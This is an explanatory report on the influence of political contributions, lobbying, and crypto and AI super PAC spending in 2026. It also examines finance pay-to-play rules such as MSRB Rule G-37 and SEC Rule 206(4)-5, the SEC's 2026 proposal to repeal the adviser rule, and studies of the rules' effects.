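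Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found much larger gains in close special elections, which fill seats that become vacant between regular elections. Companies that backed the winners did better than those that backed the losers by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their share value. Even the lowest figure is more than five times the maximum that Fowler and his co-authors allow. A special election usually happens on a day with little other political news, which may make investors' reactions easier to detect. But special elections are rare, and an estimate based on thousands of races deserves more weight.

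Both studies may understate the value of donations. A company that backed the loser can start giving to the winner the following week. The offices in Kalla and Broockman's experiment were also more welcoming to donors who may not have given to them. If winners treat all donors well, companies that backed the loser will do about as well as those that backed the winner, even if donating helps companies. Both studies also examine contributions to candidates, which are far smaller than the gifts super PACs receive.

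### Lobbying before the 2008 financial crisis

Companies spend far more on lobbying than on PAC contributions. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) puts lobbying at close to 90 percent of what US interest groups spent on the two together between 1999 and 2006. The three International Monetary Fund economists combined lobbying reports with the mortgage records of almost 9,000 lenders. The reports name the bills a company lobbied on, so the economists could identify lobbying about mortgage rules.

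Lenders that lobbied on these rules made riskier loans. Their average mortgage was larger relative to the borrower's income, by about 8 percent of the typical ratio. In areas where these lenders had expanded fastest, more borrowers were behind on their payments in 2008. Lenders that lobbied were also about 7 percentage points more likely to get money from the government's bailout, which went to fewer than 1 percent of lenders in the data.

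Two results suggest that mortgage rules mattered to these lenders in particular. Lobbying on unrelated financial issues was not associated with larger loans. And when states passed laws against predatory lending, the lenders that had lobbied most cut their loans relative to income by more than others did. These results weaken the alternative explanation that aggressive companies both lobby more and lend more recklessly.

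Igan and colleagues don't show that lobbying changed the rules. They warn against reading their results as cause and effect, because lenders that already planned to take risks had the most reason to lobby. In their data, 93 percent of bills to tighten regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law, but most bills of any kind fail in Congress. They also could not establish whether the lenders were seeking favours or had come to believe the loans were safe and then convinced officials.

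The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Votes on major bills depend heavily on party and voters at home, so a donation of a few thousand dollars can change little. Few voters follow the details of mortgage regulation, and companies spend much more on lobbying over such details than on donations. Donations may help companies get a meeting, and lobbyists may then do the persuading. That would fit most of the findings, but none of these studies follows a single policy from the donation to the final rule.

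### Fairshake and the stablecoin law

The cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign is the main reason to think super PACs might achieve more than ordinary contributions. Fairshake and its affiliated committees rewarded allies and punished opponents in both parties. They spent $130 million by White's count and $200 million according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

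In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar). By July 2026, a broader bill on crypto markets favoured by the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple had also made progress. CNBC presents both as results of the spending.

That may be partly right, but the 2024 elections also gave Republicans control of the White House and both chambers of Congress, and Trump had campaigned in support of crypto. A similar law might have passed anyway. Fairshake's influence would be easiest to see among Democrats, because the bill needed some of their votes to pass the Senate. Those Democrats may have wanted the industry's support or feared its opposition. Or they may simply have thought that stablecoins needed federal rules, in which case the law was not an example of regulatory capture.

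### The AI groups' record in 2026

The AI groups' version of this strategy seemed to succeed at first. By early July, candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of their 26 primaries, according to CNBC, with only Jesse Jackson Jr. losing. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all of them won except Alex Bores in New York.

A high win rate means little if most of the candidates were going to win anyway. Suppose a group backs 28 candidates. Twenty-four are safe, with a 98 percent chance of winning, and four are in races that could go either way. If the group's money has no effect at all, the expected number of winners is:

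(24 × 0.98) + (4 × 0.50) = 25.5, or 91 percent.

Suppose the group's advertising is extremely effective and raises the chances of the four uncertain candidates from 50 to 70 percent. The expected number of winners is then 26.3, or 94 percent. If the advertising backfires and cuts their chances to 30 percent, the group can still expect 24.7 winners, or 88 percent. The group could truthfully claim a win rate of about nine in ten in all three cases. A better test would compare the results with each candidate's chances before the group spent anything.

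Crypto and AI super PACs, which White's *Election results* tracks together, got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91 percent), but only 72 percent of their primary spending was on the winning side. In the general election, they won the safe races, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Few of the AI groups' general-election races were competitive, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested ones.

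Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina Senate candidate Darline Graham than on any other candidate in the general election, but she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races also lost.

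But these losses don't prove that the money was useless. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Many Republicans would therefore have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. One result can't show whether the help narrowed Graham's defeat or lost her votes by linking her to data centres. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

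The Bores primary is no easier to interpret. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, who lost even though Public First spent about $15 million on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI safety law as Bores, the RAISE Act, and supported a moratorium on building data centres. The district will therefore have a representative whose record on AI is much like Bores's.

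Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin has an interest in that conclusion, and Public First's $15 million could also explain the rise.

Spending on safe candidates makes more sense as a way to gain their goodwill than as a way to change who sits in Congress. For example, crypto and AI super PACs spent $512,385 supporting Josh Gottheimer in a New Jersey district that forecasters considered solidly Democratic, which probably bought them access, if it bought anything.

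### Deterring lawmakers

AI groups may not need to win many elections if their spending deters other lawmakers from opposing them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) lists defeating lawmakers who push for tougher rules as one of the industry's aims. A legislator who saw $8 million of advertising against Bores might decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk, even if the advertising didn't cause his defeat.

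The threat of spending could partly answer Tullock's question about why there is so little money in politics, since a threat costs nothing if nobody has to carry it out. Kalla and Broockman, drawing on earlier work, compare researchers who count only the money spent to police who decide that guns play little part in robbery because robbers rarely fire them. The roughly $20 million that Leading the Future had left after the election would pay for only two more campaigns like the one against Bores, but any legislator considering an AI bill could worry about being one of the targets.

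The same argument makes deterrence very hard to measure. The evidence would be bills that nobody introduced, and legislators rarely announce that they have given in to a threat. Those who speak out against the industry are the ones it failed to deter, so their success is weak evidence about everyone else.

Still, some evidence from 2026 counts against a strong effect. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign, and won his race for the state Senate. Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress, though he has an obvious reason to say so. If voters dislike AI companies enough, the companies' opposition could even help a candidate.

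New York's RAISE Act shows how hard it is to separate deterrence from other causes. Before signing the act, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, which brought it closer to a similar California law. Leading the Future then supported the law but still spent millions against Bores, who had wanted the stronger version. Hochul may have been responding to lobbying, to the possibility of hostile spending, or to California's example.

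### What a limit on contributions could change

A limit on contributions to candidates would mainly affect access, and even there it might do little if it covered only the officials who regulate or buy from a company. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, offices gave better treatment to people who had donated to unnamed campaigns, so someone barred from giving to one official might still benefit from having given to others. Contributions seem to have little effect on votes, so a tighter limit probably wouldn't change many of them. Government contracts differ because an official can direct a payment to a particular donor. Regulators designed the finance industry's pay-to-play rules for that situation.

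Companies that reach a contribution limit may spend more in other ways. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018), in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, found that large US companies whose PACs had reached the limit of $10,000 per candidate spent an extra $549,000 to $1.6 million on lobbying per election cycle. Their chief executives gave more too. The estimate assumes that lobbying would otherwise rise gradually as donations approach the limit, and a company that gives the maximum may have more at stake that year. But if even part of the increase is a response to the limit, the company is moving money towards an activity that may influence policy more.

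Investors seem to expect limits on corporate political giving to have little effect on what companies are worth. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined share prices around major changes to the campaign finance rules. The changes affected hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving but had no apparent effect on share prices. The paper concludes that donations don't bring large returns. But share prices would also have stayed the same if investors expected companies to gain the same influence in other ways.

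Political money influences elections and deters legislators mostly through super PACs. Only a limit on gifts to super PACs, or on their spending, would restrict this directly; limits on lobbying or on gifts to candidates would not. Tightening only the limits on gifts to candidates could even strengthen deterrence, because a legislator under attack would have less money to pay for a reply.

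## How pay-to-play rules in finance work

Pay-to-play rules in finance apply to firms that sell services to state and local governments. The officials who choose these firms often need campaign money. A contribution can cost a firm two years of income from a government client, though the rules don't forbid anyone from contributing.

### From municipal bonds to pension funds

A city or state that wants to borrow money usually hires a securities dealer, known as an underwriter, to buy its bonds and resell them to investors. It can ask dealers for competing bids or negotiate with a dealer of its choice, and negotiation gives officials more room to favour their donors. After scandals in the early 1990s over underwriters' contributions to the officials who hired them, the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB), which writes the rules for dealers in these bonds, introduced Rule G-37 in 1994.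 Under the rule, a dealer that contributes to such an official loses negotiated bond business with that official's government for two years, but may still bid in its competitive bond sales.

Public pension funds have far more money to hand out. *Making pensions corrupt again* (Sims, 2026) reports that there are more than 5,000 of them, with $6.5 trillion in assets. The funds pay investment advisers, firms that manage money for clients, to invest much of it. Elected officials often help choose the advisers, and in New York the state comptroller alone controls the main state fund.

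In 2009, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, proposed a pay-to-play rule for them. The proposal described cases in New York, New Mexico, Illinois, Ohio, Connecticut and Florida, according to *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Pay-to-Play Rule* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher. In Connecticut, the state treasurer, Paul Silvester, had taken kickbacks for investing pension money with particular firms. In New York, the SEC accused Henry Morris, the comptroller's political adviser, of collecting millions of dollars from firms that wanted the state fund's business. The SEC adopted the investment adviser rule, Rule 206(4)-5, in July 2010.

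Kickbacks were already illegal, but the SEC responded by also restricting contributions that were legal. The SEC's *Political Contributions by Certain Investment Advisers* (2010) explains that the people involved rarely make such a deal explicit, so it is difficult to prove. A rule that applies regardless of the donor's intent avoids this problem. But many of the scandals involved secret payments to officials and middlemen, which differ from publicly disclosed campaign contributions. The scandals are therefore stronger evidence for the rule's restrictions on middlemen than for its restrictions on contributions.

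The SEC modelled the adviser rule largely on G-37, and regulators later wrote similar rules for other firms. Two of these cover dealers in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as interest at a fixed rate for interest at a variable one. Governments use swaps to manage the cost of their debts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, wrote one of the rules, and the SEC wrote the other for swaps based on securities. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, wrote a rule for those who help advisers win government clients.

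| Rule | Year adopted | Firms covered | What a contribution can cost the firm for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRB Rule G-37 | 1994 | Municipal bond dealers, and later municipal advisors | Negotiated bond business with the government |
| SEC Rule 206(4)-5 | 2010 | Investment advisers | Pay for advising the government |
| CFTC Rule 23.451 | 2012 | Swap dealers | Swaps with the government |
| SEC Rule 15Fh-6 | 2016 | Dealers in security-based swaps | Security-based swaps with the government |
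| FINRA Rule 2030 | 2016 | Brokers who seek government clients for advisers | Pay for seeking the government's business |

### Which contributions count under the adviser rule

The adviser rule counts contributions by the firm and by its covered associates. Covered associates are the firm's executives, employees who seek business from governments, the supervisors of those employees, and any PAC that the firm or these people control. Executives include the president, the heads of main divisions and anyone else who makes policy for the firm. An analyst who has none of these roles is not a covered associate and may give as much as election law allows.

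The recipient must be an "official", which means anyone who holds or is seeking an elected office that can influence the choice of adviser or appoint someone who can. This includes a state treasurer who sits on a pension board, a governor who appoints one of the board's members, and a candidate for governor, even one who has never held office.

The rule normally doesn't cover contributions to members of Congress, because they have no say over state pension funds. But it does cover contributions to a state or local official who runs for federal office, as Tang, Pugh and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEC Proposes Rescission of Investment Adviser Pay-to-Play Rule*. In the 2024 presidential election, it applied to Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, because he was also governor of Minnesota and sat on the board that invests the state's pension money. A contribution to his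 national campaign could have cost an adviser its fees from Minnesota.

Under a de minimis exception, covered associates may still give up to $350 per election to an official they can vote for and up to $150 to one they can't. Primary and general elections count separately, so an associate who can vote for a candidate can give that candidate $700 across the two. The $350 limit is a tenth of what an individual could give a federal candidate per election in the 2026 cycle. The firm has no such allowance, so any contribution from its own funds counts.

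### The time-out and its exceptions

A contribution above the limit starts a two-year time-out, during which the adviser may not accept pay for advising the government client. The adviser can keep working for free, and may have to for a while, because advisers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests and can't simply abandon a pension fund's investments. The time-out continues even if the donor leaves the firm.

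The rule also applies when a pension fund invests in a private equity or hedge fund, and it treats the fund's manager as if the manager advised the pension fund directly. Investors in a private equity fund often can't withdraw for years, so during a time-out the manager continues to invest the pension fund's money but has to give up the fees on it.

A firm can also trigger a time-out by hiring or promoting someone who has already contributed. This "look-back" covers the previous two years if the new covered associate will seek government clients, and the previous six months otherwise. Suppose someone gave a governor $5,000 in March 2025 and joins an adviser as an executive in June 2026, 15 months later. If she won't seek government clients, her contribution falls outside the six-month look-back and doesn't trigger a time-out. If she will, the firm can't accept pay from the state's pension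 fund until March 2027, two years after her contribution.

The rule also restricts what firms can do through other people. An adviser may not pay an outsider to seek government business unless the outsider is a "regulated person", such as a broker subject to its own pay-to-play rule. FINRA wrote Rule 2030 partly so that brokers could qualify. Advisers and their covered associates also may not solicit or coordinate contributions to an official whose government they work for or hope to work for, or payments to political parties in that state or locality. An executive who collects cheques for the governor's party can therefore break the rule without contributing any money.

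A broader provision makes it illegal to do anything indirectly that would break the rule if done directly. If an executive gives her husband $1,000 to pass on to the treasurer's campaign, the contribution counts as hers, but not if he gives his own money for his own reasons. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence of the couple's intent, which the rest of the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

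A firm can rarely avoid the penalty by having a contribution returned. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) lists three conditions for this exception: the contribution must be no more than $350, the firm must discover it within four months, and the donor must get the money back within 60 days of the discovery. Local voters can already give $350, so in practice the exception helps only people who gave between $150 and $350 to an official they couldn't vote for. Each employee can use it only once. In any other case, the firm has to ask for an exemption from the SEC, which decides case by case.

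### A $1,000 contribution and $4 million in fees

Suppose an adviser earns $2 million a year from a state pension fund. On 1 March 2026, one of its executives, who lives in the state, gives $1,000 to the state treasurer's re-election campaign. The treasurer sits on the pension fund's board. The executive has exceeded the limit by $650, so the adviser can't accept fees from the fund until 1 March 2028:

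$2 million × 2 years = $4 million, or 4,000 times the contribution.

If the firm discovers the contribution on 1 December 2026, it has to give back the $1.5 million in fees it has earned over nine months and forgo another $2.5 million. Even if the treasurer refunds the $1,000 the same day, the firm still loses the fees, because the exception for returned contributions covers only contributions of up to $350.

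Small changes to the facts can make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Fees lost |
|---|---|
| The executive gives $350 | None |
| The executive gives $350 but lives in another state | $4 million, unless she gets the money back in time |
| The treasurer loses the election | $4 million |
| The executive leaves the firm the next day | $4 million |
| An analyst who is not a covered associate gives the $1,000 | None |
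| The executive gives the $1,000 to a member of Congress who holds no state office | None |
| The adviser has no government clients and seeks none | None |

The loss depends on how much the client pays, regardless of how much the donor gave. A $351 contribution would cost this firm as much as a $100,000 one. The rule therefore deters contributions most at firms that earn a lot from governments, and hardly at all at firms that earn nothing from them.

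Even a heavy loss might not deter a firm that expects a long contract. If a contribution won this adviser a ten-year contract at $2 million a year, it would lose $4 million in fees during the time-out but still collect $16 million. To stop that, regulators would have to prove bribery or fraud, or the pension fund would have to choose another adviser.

### Enforcement without proof of intent

The rule imposes strict liability, which means the SEC doesn't need to show that a contribution influenced anyone or that the donor wanted it to. This makes cases fairly easy to bring, since investigators can often compare public campaign records with a list of a firm's clients. The SEC has used the rule against firms since 2014, sometimes against several at once. In January 2017, it settled with ten firms, which paid penalties of $35,000 to $100,000 each.

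The SEC's cases often resemble those in its 2022 sweep, when it settled with four advisers over contributions of $1,000 or less, for penalties of $45,000 to $95,000. Simpson Thacher notes that in all four cases the government had invested with the adviser before the contribution. In two cases the candidate lost, and in two the donors tried to get their money back. Hester Peirce adds in *SEC Commissioner Peirce Discusses Proposed Rescission of Pay-to-Play Rule* that in three of the cases the governments had invested in funds that investors generally couldn't leave. In the fourth, the donor became a covered associate only when promoted two months after contributing.

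In 2024, an investment adviser paid $95,000 under the SEC's pay-to-play rule because an employee had given an official $7,150 some months before joining the firm. The employee had recovered the full contribution, and the government client was already invested in the adviser's fund. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented from two settlements under the rule that year.

None of the 2022 and 2024 cases includes evidence that anyone was trying to buy business. Critics infer that the rule mostly punishes innocent mistakes, and for these firms they may well be right. In the 2022 cases, the governments' money was already committed, so there was less for a contribution to win. But the SEC didn't have to look for a corrupt motive, so the lack of a finding doesn't prove that there was none. If the rule works, people who want to buy influence will avoid the contributions it covers, and most of those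 caught will be people who forgot or misunderstood it. These cases therefore can't show whether the rule works. That would take evidence on how firms changed their giving and whether they found other ways to pay for influence.

The penalties are also much smaller than the fees at stake, so most of the rule's deterrent effect comes from the time-out. The largest penalty in 2022 was $95,000, less than three weeks' fees for the adviser in the example.

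### What compliance costs firms and their staff

To avoid a time-out, a firm needs to know about contributions before its staff make them. Many advisers require staff to get approval first, and SEC examiners routinely ask for records of these requests. Firms must also keep lists of their covered associates, government clients and contributions, and check the past contributions of people they want to hire.

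Some firms ban contributions altogether. *SEC Proposes Rescission of Political Contribution Rule for Investment Advisers* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, cites a 2024 industry survey in which 12.41 percent of responding advisers did so. Such a ban goes well beyond the rule, which allows small contributions to anyone and usually doesn't cover federal candidates. But a ban is simpler to administer, and most of the burden falls on employees.

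A substantial share of advisers, about one in eight, ban political contributions completely, but the rest comply without doing so. Advisers with no government clients have little reason to ban contributions, so bans could be more common among those that manage public pension money. Some firms without a complete ban may still ban state and local contributions while allowing federal ones.

The rule is particularly awkward for employees who run for office. Peirce points out that they can't raise money from colleagues and supporters in the advisory business the way other candidates can. Colleagues who are covered associates can give no more than the de minimis limit if the office has influence over a pension fund their firm works for.

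The SEC receives only about two exemption requests a year, and advisers describe the process as slow and expensive. A firm that stands to lose $4 million in fees would probably still apply, but one that stands to lose $50,000 may find it cheaper to give up the fees.

### The 2026 proposal to repeal the rule

On 3 September 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the adviser rule, along with the requirement to keep records of contributions. The official notice appeared on 10 September, and the public had until 9 November to comment. The SEC (2026) said the rule had caused "significant unintended consequences", such as firms banning contributions, and that small mistakes could cause very large losses.

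In *Statement on Proposal to Rescind “Pay-to-Play” Rule*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) argued that people shouldn't have to choose between their political speech and a job in a particular industry. He said the SEC was "not the nation's elections regulator" and that political contributions were a matter for election law and for state and local governments. The SEC also argued that the rule can deprive pension funds of the best or cheapest adviser and discourage firms from hiring good people who have contributed.

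The SEC estimates that repeal would save advisers about $416 million a year. The average saving would be $3,750 for a smaller firm, $161,500 for a medium-sized one and $323,000 for a larger one. Advisers would first spend about $51 million in total reviewing and changing their procedures, an amount the estimated savings would cover in under seven weeks. The savings could be smaller, since the SEC acknowledges that some firms may keep their present procedures.

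The $416 million in compliance costs is 0.0064 percent of the $6.5 trillion in public pension funds, or 64 cents a year for every $10,000. If the rule improves the funds' returns after fees by more than that, for example by stopping officials from hiring expensive or incompetent advisers, its benefits exceed these costs. The required improvement is small, but it can't be assumed, because many officials might have chosen the same advisers anyway and determined donors may have found ways around the rule. The calculation leaves out the burden on employees who can't contribute as they would like.

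Buying pension business would still be illegal after repeal. Laws against fraud and bribery would still apply to advisers, who would still have a duty to act in their clients' interests. Firms registered with the SEC would still need written procedures to prevent violations, and the SEC would expect these to cover pay-to-play where it is a risk. Peirce notes that the SEC brought fraud cases over pay-to-play before 2010, including those against Silvester and Morris.

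Those cases show that the SEC can act without the adviser rule, but they are also among the scandals that led to it. Fraud cases usually require investigators to find out what the parties agreed or concealed, often years later. The substitute would also be weaker for some firms. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Investment Adviser Pay-to-Play Rule* (2026) points out that the present rule covers "exempt reporting" advisers, which don't have to register fully with the SEC and include many venture capital fund managers. Without the rule, these advisers would face no formal pay-to-play restrictions under SEC rules, although the laws against fraud would still apply.

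The other federal rules would stay in force, at least for now, so a firm that is both an adviser and a broker could no longer face one set of restrictions but still have to comply with another. Peirce has asked whether regulators should repeal the other rules too, and the SEC asked the public how repealing the adviser rule would affect them.

### Alternatives to repeal

The SEC also asked for views on keeping a milder version of the rule. Possible changes include raising the de minimis limits to $3,500 or some other amount, shortening or removing the time-out and the look-back, covering fewer officials and employees, and making exemptions easier to get. *SEC Proposes Rescission of Investment Adviser Pay-to-Play Rule* (Hong, Ricciardelli and Rosen, 2026) also mentions replacing strict liability with a more flexible standard and requiring advisers to tell the SEC how they deal with pay-to-play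 risks.

A $3,500 limit would resolve many of the cases that critics object to. All four advisers in the 2022 sweep would have been within the limit, and so would the firm in the example. The $7,150 contribution in the 2024 case would still have broken the rule. A higher limit would also make it easier for a firm's staff to give large amounts together. Ten executives who live in the state can now give a treasurer a total of $3,500 in each election, but the higher limit would let them give $35,000. If someone organised the contributions, the ban on coordinating them would apply, but regulators would have to prove the coordination.

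Other faults would be easy to fix without changing who may contribute or how much. For example, the SEC could let a firm avoid the time-out whenever it promptly reports a contribution and the donor gets the money back. It could also shorten the look-back for people who contributed before they had any connection to the firm. Most of the problems the SEC describes, such as small contributions, accidental violations and restrictions on hiring, are reasons to amend the rule. They justify repeal only if the rule prevents little corruption or if no amended version could avoid serious harm to political speech. However, the SEC also objects to some basic features of the rule, above all the automatic ban on pay, which raising the contribution limit would not remove.

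### Supporters and opponents

The day the proposal appeared, eight industry groups welcomed it in a joint statement, SIFMA's *Financial trade associations issue joint statement on political contributions rule* (2026). They said that repeal would let "all Americans" take part in politics on equal terms, and that other federal, state and local safeguards had made the rule obsolete. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment Letter on Proposed Rescission of Pay-to-Play Rule* (2026) also supports repeal. These groups' members would save most of the $416 million, so their support was predictable, but the burdens they describe are real.

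Opponents dispute that other safeguards are enough. Axios' *SEC wants to end pay-to-play prohibition for private equity* (2026) notes that the SEC created the rule because state and local laws had failed. Today, some places refuse to hire advisers that have contributed to certain officials, others only require firms to disclose their contributions, and some have no comparable rule. Without the federal rule, a pension fund's protection would depend largely on where it is and on the officials whose campaigns the rule was meant to keep separate from the fund's business.

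Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues in *SEC Makes Buying Politicians Great Again* (2026) that the rule suppressed corruption rather than speech, and that repeal would harm pension funds. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, warned that public employees' retirement money could become less safe. Public Citizen and Common Cause, which both campaign for tighter limits on political money, filed a joint comment against the proposal.

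Both sides are partly right about speech. The rule lets every employee contribute, and firms have chosen to ban contributions completely. But they do so because of the rule, and an employee who may lose her job over a $500 contribution is hardly free to make it. Peirce has asked whether advisers would keep their bans after repeal. If many did, either to comply with state laws or because the bans are simple to run, repeal would remove a safeguard for pension funds and do less for employees' speech than its supporters expect.

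As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have adopted a final rule repealing the adviser rule. According to the law firm Lowenstein, a repeal could take effect no sooner than 60 days after the SEC publishes the final rule. The adviser rule therefore applied throughout the 2026 midterm elections and will remain in force until at least February 2027.

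## What the finance rules changed and how firms got round them

A pay-to-play rule can have three separate effects. Firms and their staff may contribute less to the officials who choose contractors. Those officials may stop favouring firms that contribute. And the public may get better terms, such as lower fees on its bonds or higher returns for its pension funds.

Each of these can happen without the others. If people who never wanted to buy influence stop contributing, contributions fall but favouritism doesn't. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, takes roughly this view of the adviser rule. *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Investment Adviser "Pay-to-Play" Rule* (the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 2026) quotes him as saying it "swept far beyond its intended target" and discouraged political activity whether or not anyone was corrupt. Favouritism towards donors could also fall without helping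 the public, for example if officials began hiring their friends instead.

Researchers know more about municipal bonds than about pension funds, partly because they can compare negotiated bond sales with competitive ones. In a competitive sale, the best bid normally wins, so a political contribution should make no difference. If donors get more business or charge higher fees only in negotiated sales, favouritism is the most likely explanation.

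### Fees and prices in the bond market

*Corruption, Political Connections, and Municipal Finance* (Butler, Fauver and Mortal, 2009) compared underwriting fees before and after Rule G-37. Fees were significantly higher in the years when underwriters used contributions to win business, but only in negotiated sales. Liu and Wang (2021) give the difference as 11.8 to 13.8 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the amount borrowed, or $118,000 to $138,000 on a $100 million bond issue. That is at least a quarter of the average later fee on states' negotiated sales, which was about $465,000 per $100 million between 1997 and 2015.

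This is the best evidence that a pay-to-play rule got the public better terms. A general fall in underwriting fees would have shown up in competitive sales as well. But the scandals that led to G-37 also drew attention to negotiated sales, so officials might have bargained harder even without the rule. Comparing the two periods can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the scandals.

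Fees are only part of what a government pays. An underwriter can buy the bonds too cheaply and resell them at a profit, which leaves the government with less money for the same debt. *Self-Dealing in Securities Issuance* (Brown, 2009) looked for such underpricing in 1,653 bonds that 12 states sold between 1998 and 2004, when G-37 was already in force. In negotiated sales, bonds were underpriced by about 2.3 percent more when the lead underwriter or its employees had contributed to the governor or treasurer. Contributions made no clear difference in competitive sales.

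A 2.3 percent effect on $100 million of bonds is $2.3 million, about five times the average fee. An estimate that large should be treated with some caution, especially since Brown could use only states with good records of contributions and bonds that traded within five days of issue. But if it is even partly right, some officials were still giving donors generous terms years after G-37 began.

Liu's thesis *Political Connections in the Municipal Bond Market* supports the same conclusion for local governments. Between 1994 and 2013, underwriters that made political contributions got 19.6 percent more business than those that didn't, and their fees were 4 percent higher. This is much less than the extra charge Butler and his co-authors found before the rule. The rule may therefore have reduced the cost of favouritism without ending it, but Liu compared donors with other firms, while Butler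 and his co-authors compared two periods.

### Investment advisers before and after 2011

*Pay to Play in Investment Management* (Beggs and Harvison, 2019) uses data from before and after the SEC's adviser rule. It covers all 22,017 advisers on the SEC's register between 2001 and 2016, and counts an adviser as a donor if any of its main owners or officers had contributed to a state candidate or a party committee in the previous three election cycles. It compares donors with other advisers in the same year, allowing for differences in size and type of business, and leaves out 2010 and 2011, when firms were adjusting to the rule.

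Before the rule, the share of clients that were governments was 0.82 percentage points higher among advisers that donated than among other advisers. Afterwards the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Without the largest quarter of advisers, many of which have ties to banks or brokers, the gap fell from 1.12 points to 0.26. If the rule had no effect, chance alone would produce falls this large about 7 percent of the time in the full sample and about 2 percent of the time among the smaller advisers.

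These gaps are larger than they look, because governments made up only 1.7 percent of the average adviser's clients. Beggs and Harvison calculate that the gap over the whole period, about half a percentage point, equals 390 extra government accounts for the average adviser. That figure is misleading because a few giant firms inflate the average. The median adviser had 127 accounts, and half a percent of those is less than one account. Still, a single pension fund may give an adviser tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to manage, so winning one can matter a great deal to a small firm.

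Contributions fell as well. Before the rule, advisers with more than a quarter of their clients in government were about twice as likely to be donors as advisers with no government clients. After 2011, the share of donors in the first group dropped steeply, to close to that of the second. Something that discouraged all advisers from donating would have affected both groups, so the rule is a better explanation.

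Several other results suggest that contributions had been winning business. Contributions were clearly linked to having government clients when the donor was the chief executive, an owner or a sales executive, but not when only other officers had given. This link was about eight times as strong for advisers based in states with many public pension funds and a record of political corruption as for advisers elsewhere. Contributions to federal candidates, who have no say over state pension money, showed no link.

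The study has some weaknesses. Advisers don't have to report which governments invest through their private equity or hedge funds, so a firm that moved its government clients into a fund would look as if it had lost them. Congress also changed which advisers had to register around when the rule began. Beggs and Harvison checked that this didn't explain the link between contributions and clients over the whole period, but they didn't repeat the check for the decline after 2011. Finally, the study's definition of a donor covers contributions over three election cycles. Many advisers that counted as donors in 2012 had therefore contributed before the rule existed, which could hide part of its effect.

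They also did not measure fees or investment returns. Their results are fairly good evidence of fewer contributions and less favouritism, but do not show whether pension funds ended up with better advisers.

### What contributions still bought under Rule G-37

The most detailed study of firms' behaviour under a pay-to-play rule is Liu and Wang's *Pay Now, Play Later* (2021). They followed the 94 largest underwriters of state governments' negotiated bonds, which handled about 94 percent of those sales between 1997 and 2015. G-37 made the underwriters report their political contributions every quarter. Liu and Wang matched each underwriter that contributed in a state with five that hadn't but were otherwise similar, including in their past share of that state's business.

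G-37 let an employee give up to $250 per election to a candidate the employee could vote for. Liu and Wang therefore separated contributions to candidates into those above $250, single smaller ones, and several smaller ones to the same candidate that added up to more than $250. They looked at contributions to parties separately.

| Type of contribution | Cases | Average total | Share of the state's negotiated bonds before | Share after | Change compared with similar firms |
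|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split among staff, each within the limit | 43 | $1,262 | 2.6% | 4.8% | Up within two years |
| Above the limit | 68 | $7,209 | 1.1% | 2.2% | Up in the third and fourth years |
| Small, not split | 190 | $413 | 1.9% | 2.7% | No clear change |
| To a political party | 400 | $11,929 | 5.1% | 5.1% | No clear change |

Underwriters that split their contributions gained business quickly, and they gained more when they gave a larger share of underwriters' contributions in the state. A typical difference in that share (one standard deviation) was associated with a gain of 2.3 percentage points in the firm's share of the state's bonds, on top of the 2.6 percent it had before.

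Firms that exceeded the limit gained nothing during the two-year time-out. In the third and fourth years, a similar difference in contributions was associated with a gain of 1.1 points, which nearly doubled their original share. The time-out seems to have delayed these firms' reward rather than removed it. Large national underwriters were the most likely to exceed the limit, usually in states where negotiated sales were growing fast. Regional firms, which depend more on a few nearby states and can less easily afford two years without business, tended to split their contributions.

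Liu and Wang tested whether something other than favouritism could explain the gains, such as an underwriter contributing in a state where it was already opening an office or hiring good salespeople. Better skills should also help a firm win competitive sales, but donors' share of those did not rise. Contributions to losing candidates brought no clear gain either. With split contributions, the advantage of backing a winner also held in elections decided by less than 10 points, where firms would have had trouble predicting the winner. For contributions above the limit, the results for winners and losers were too imprecise to tell apart, and only seven cases involved close elections.

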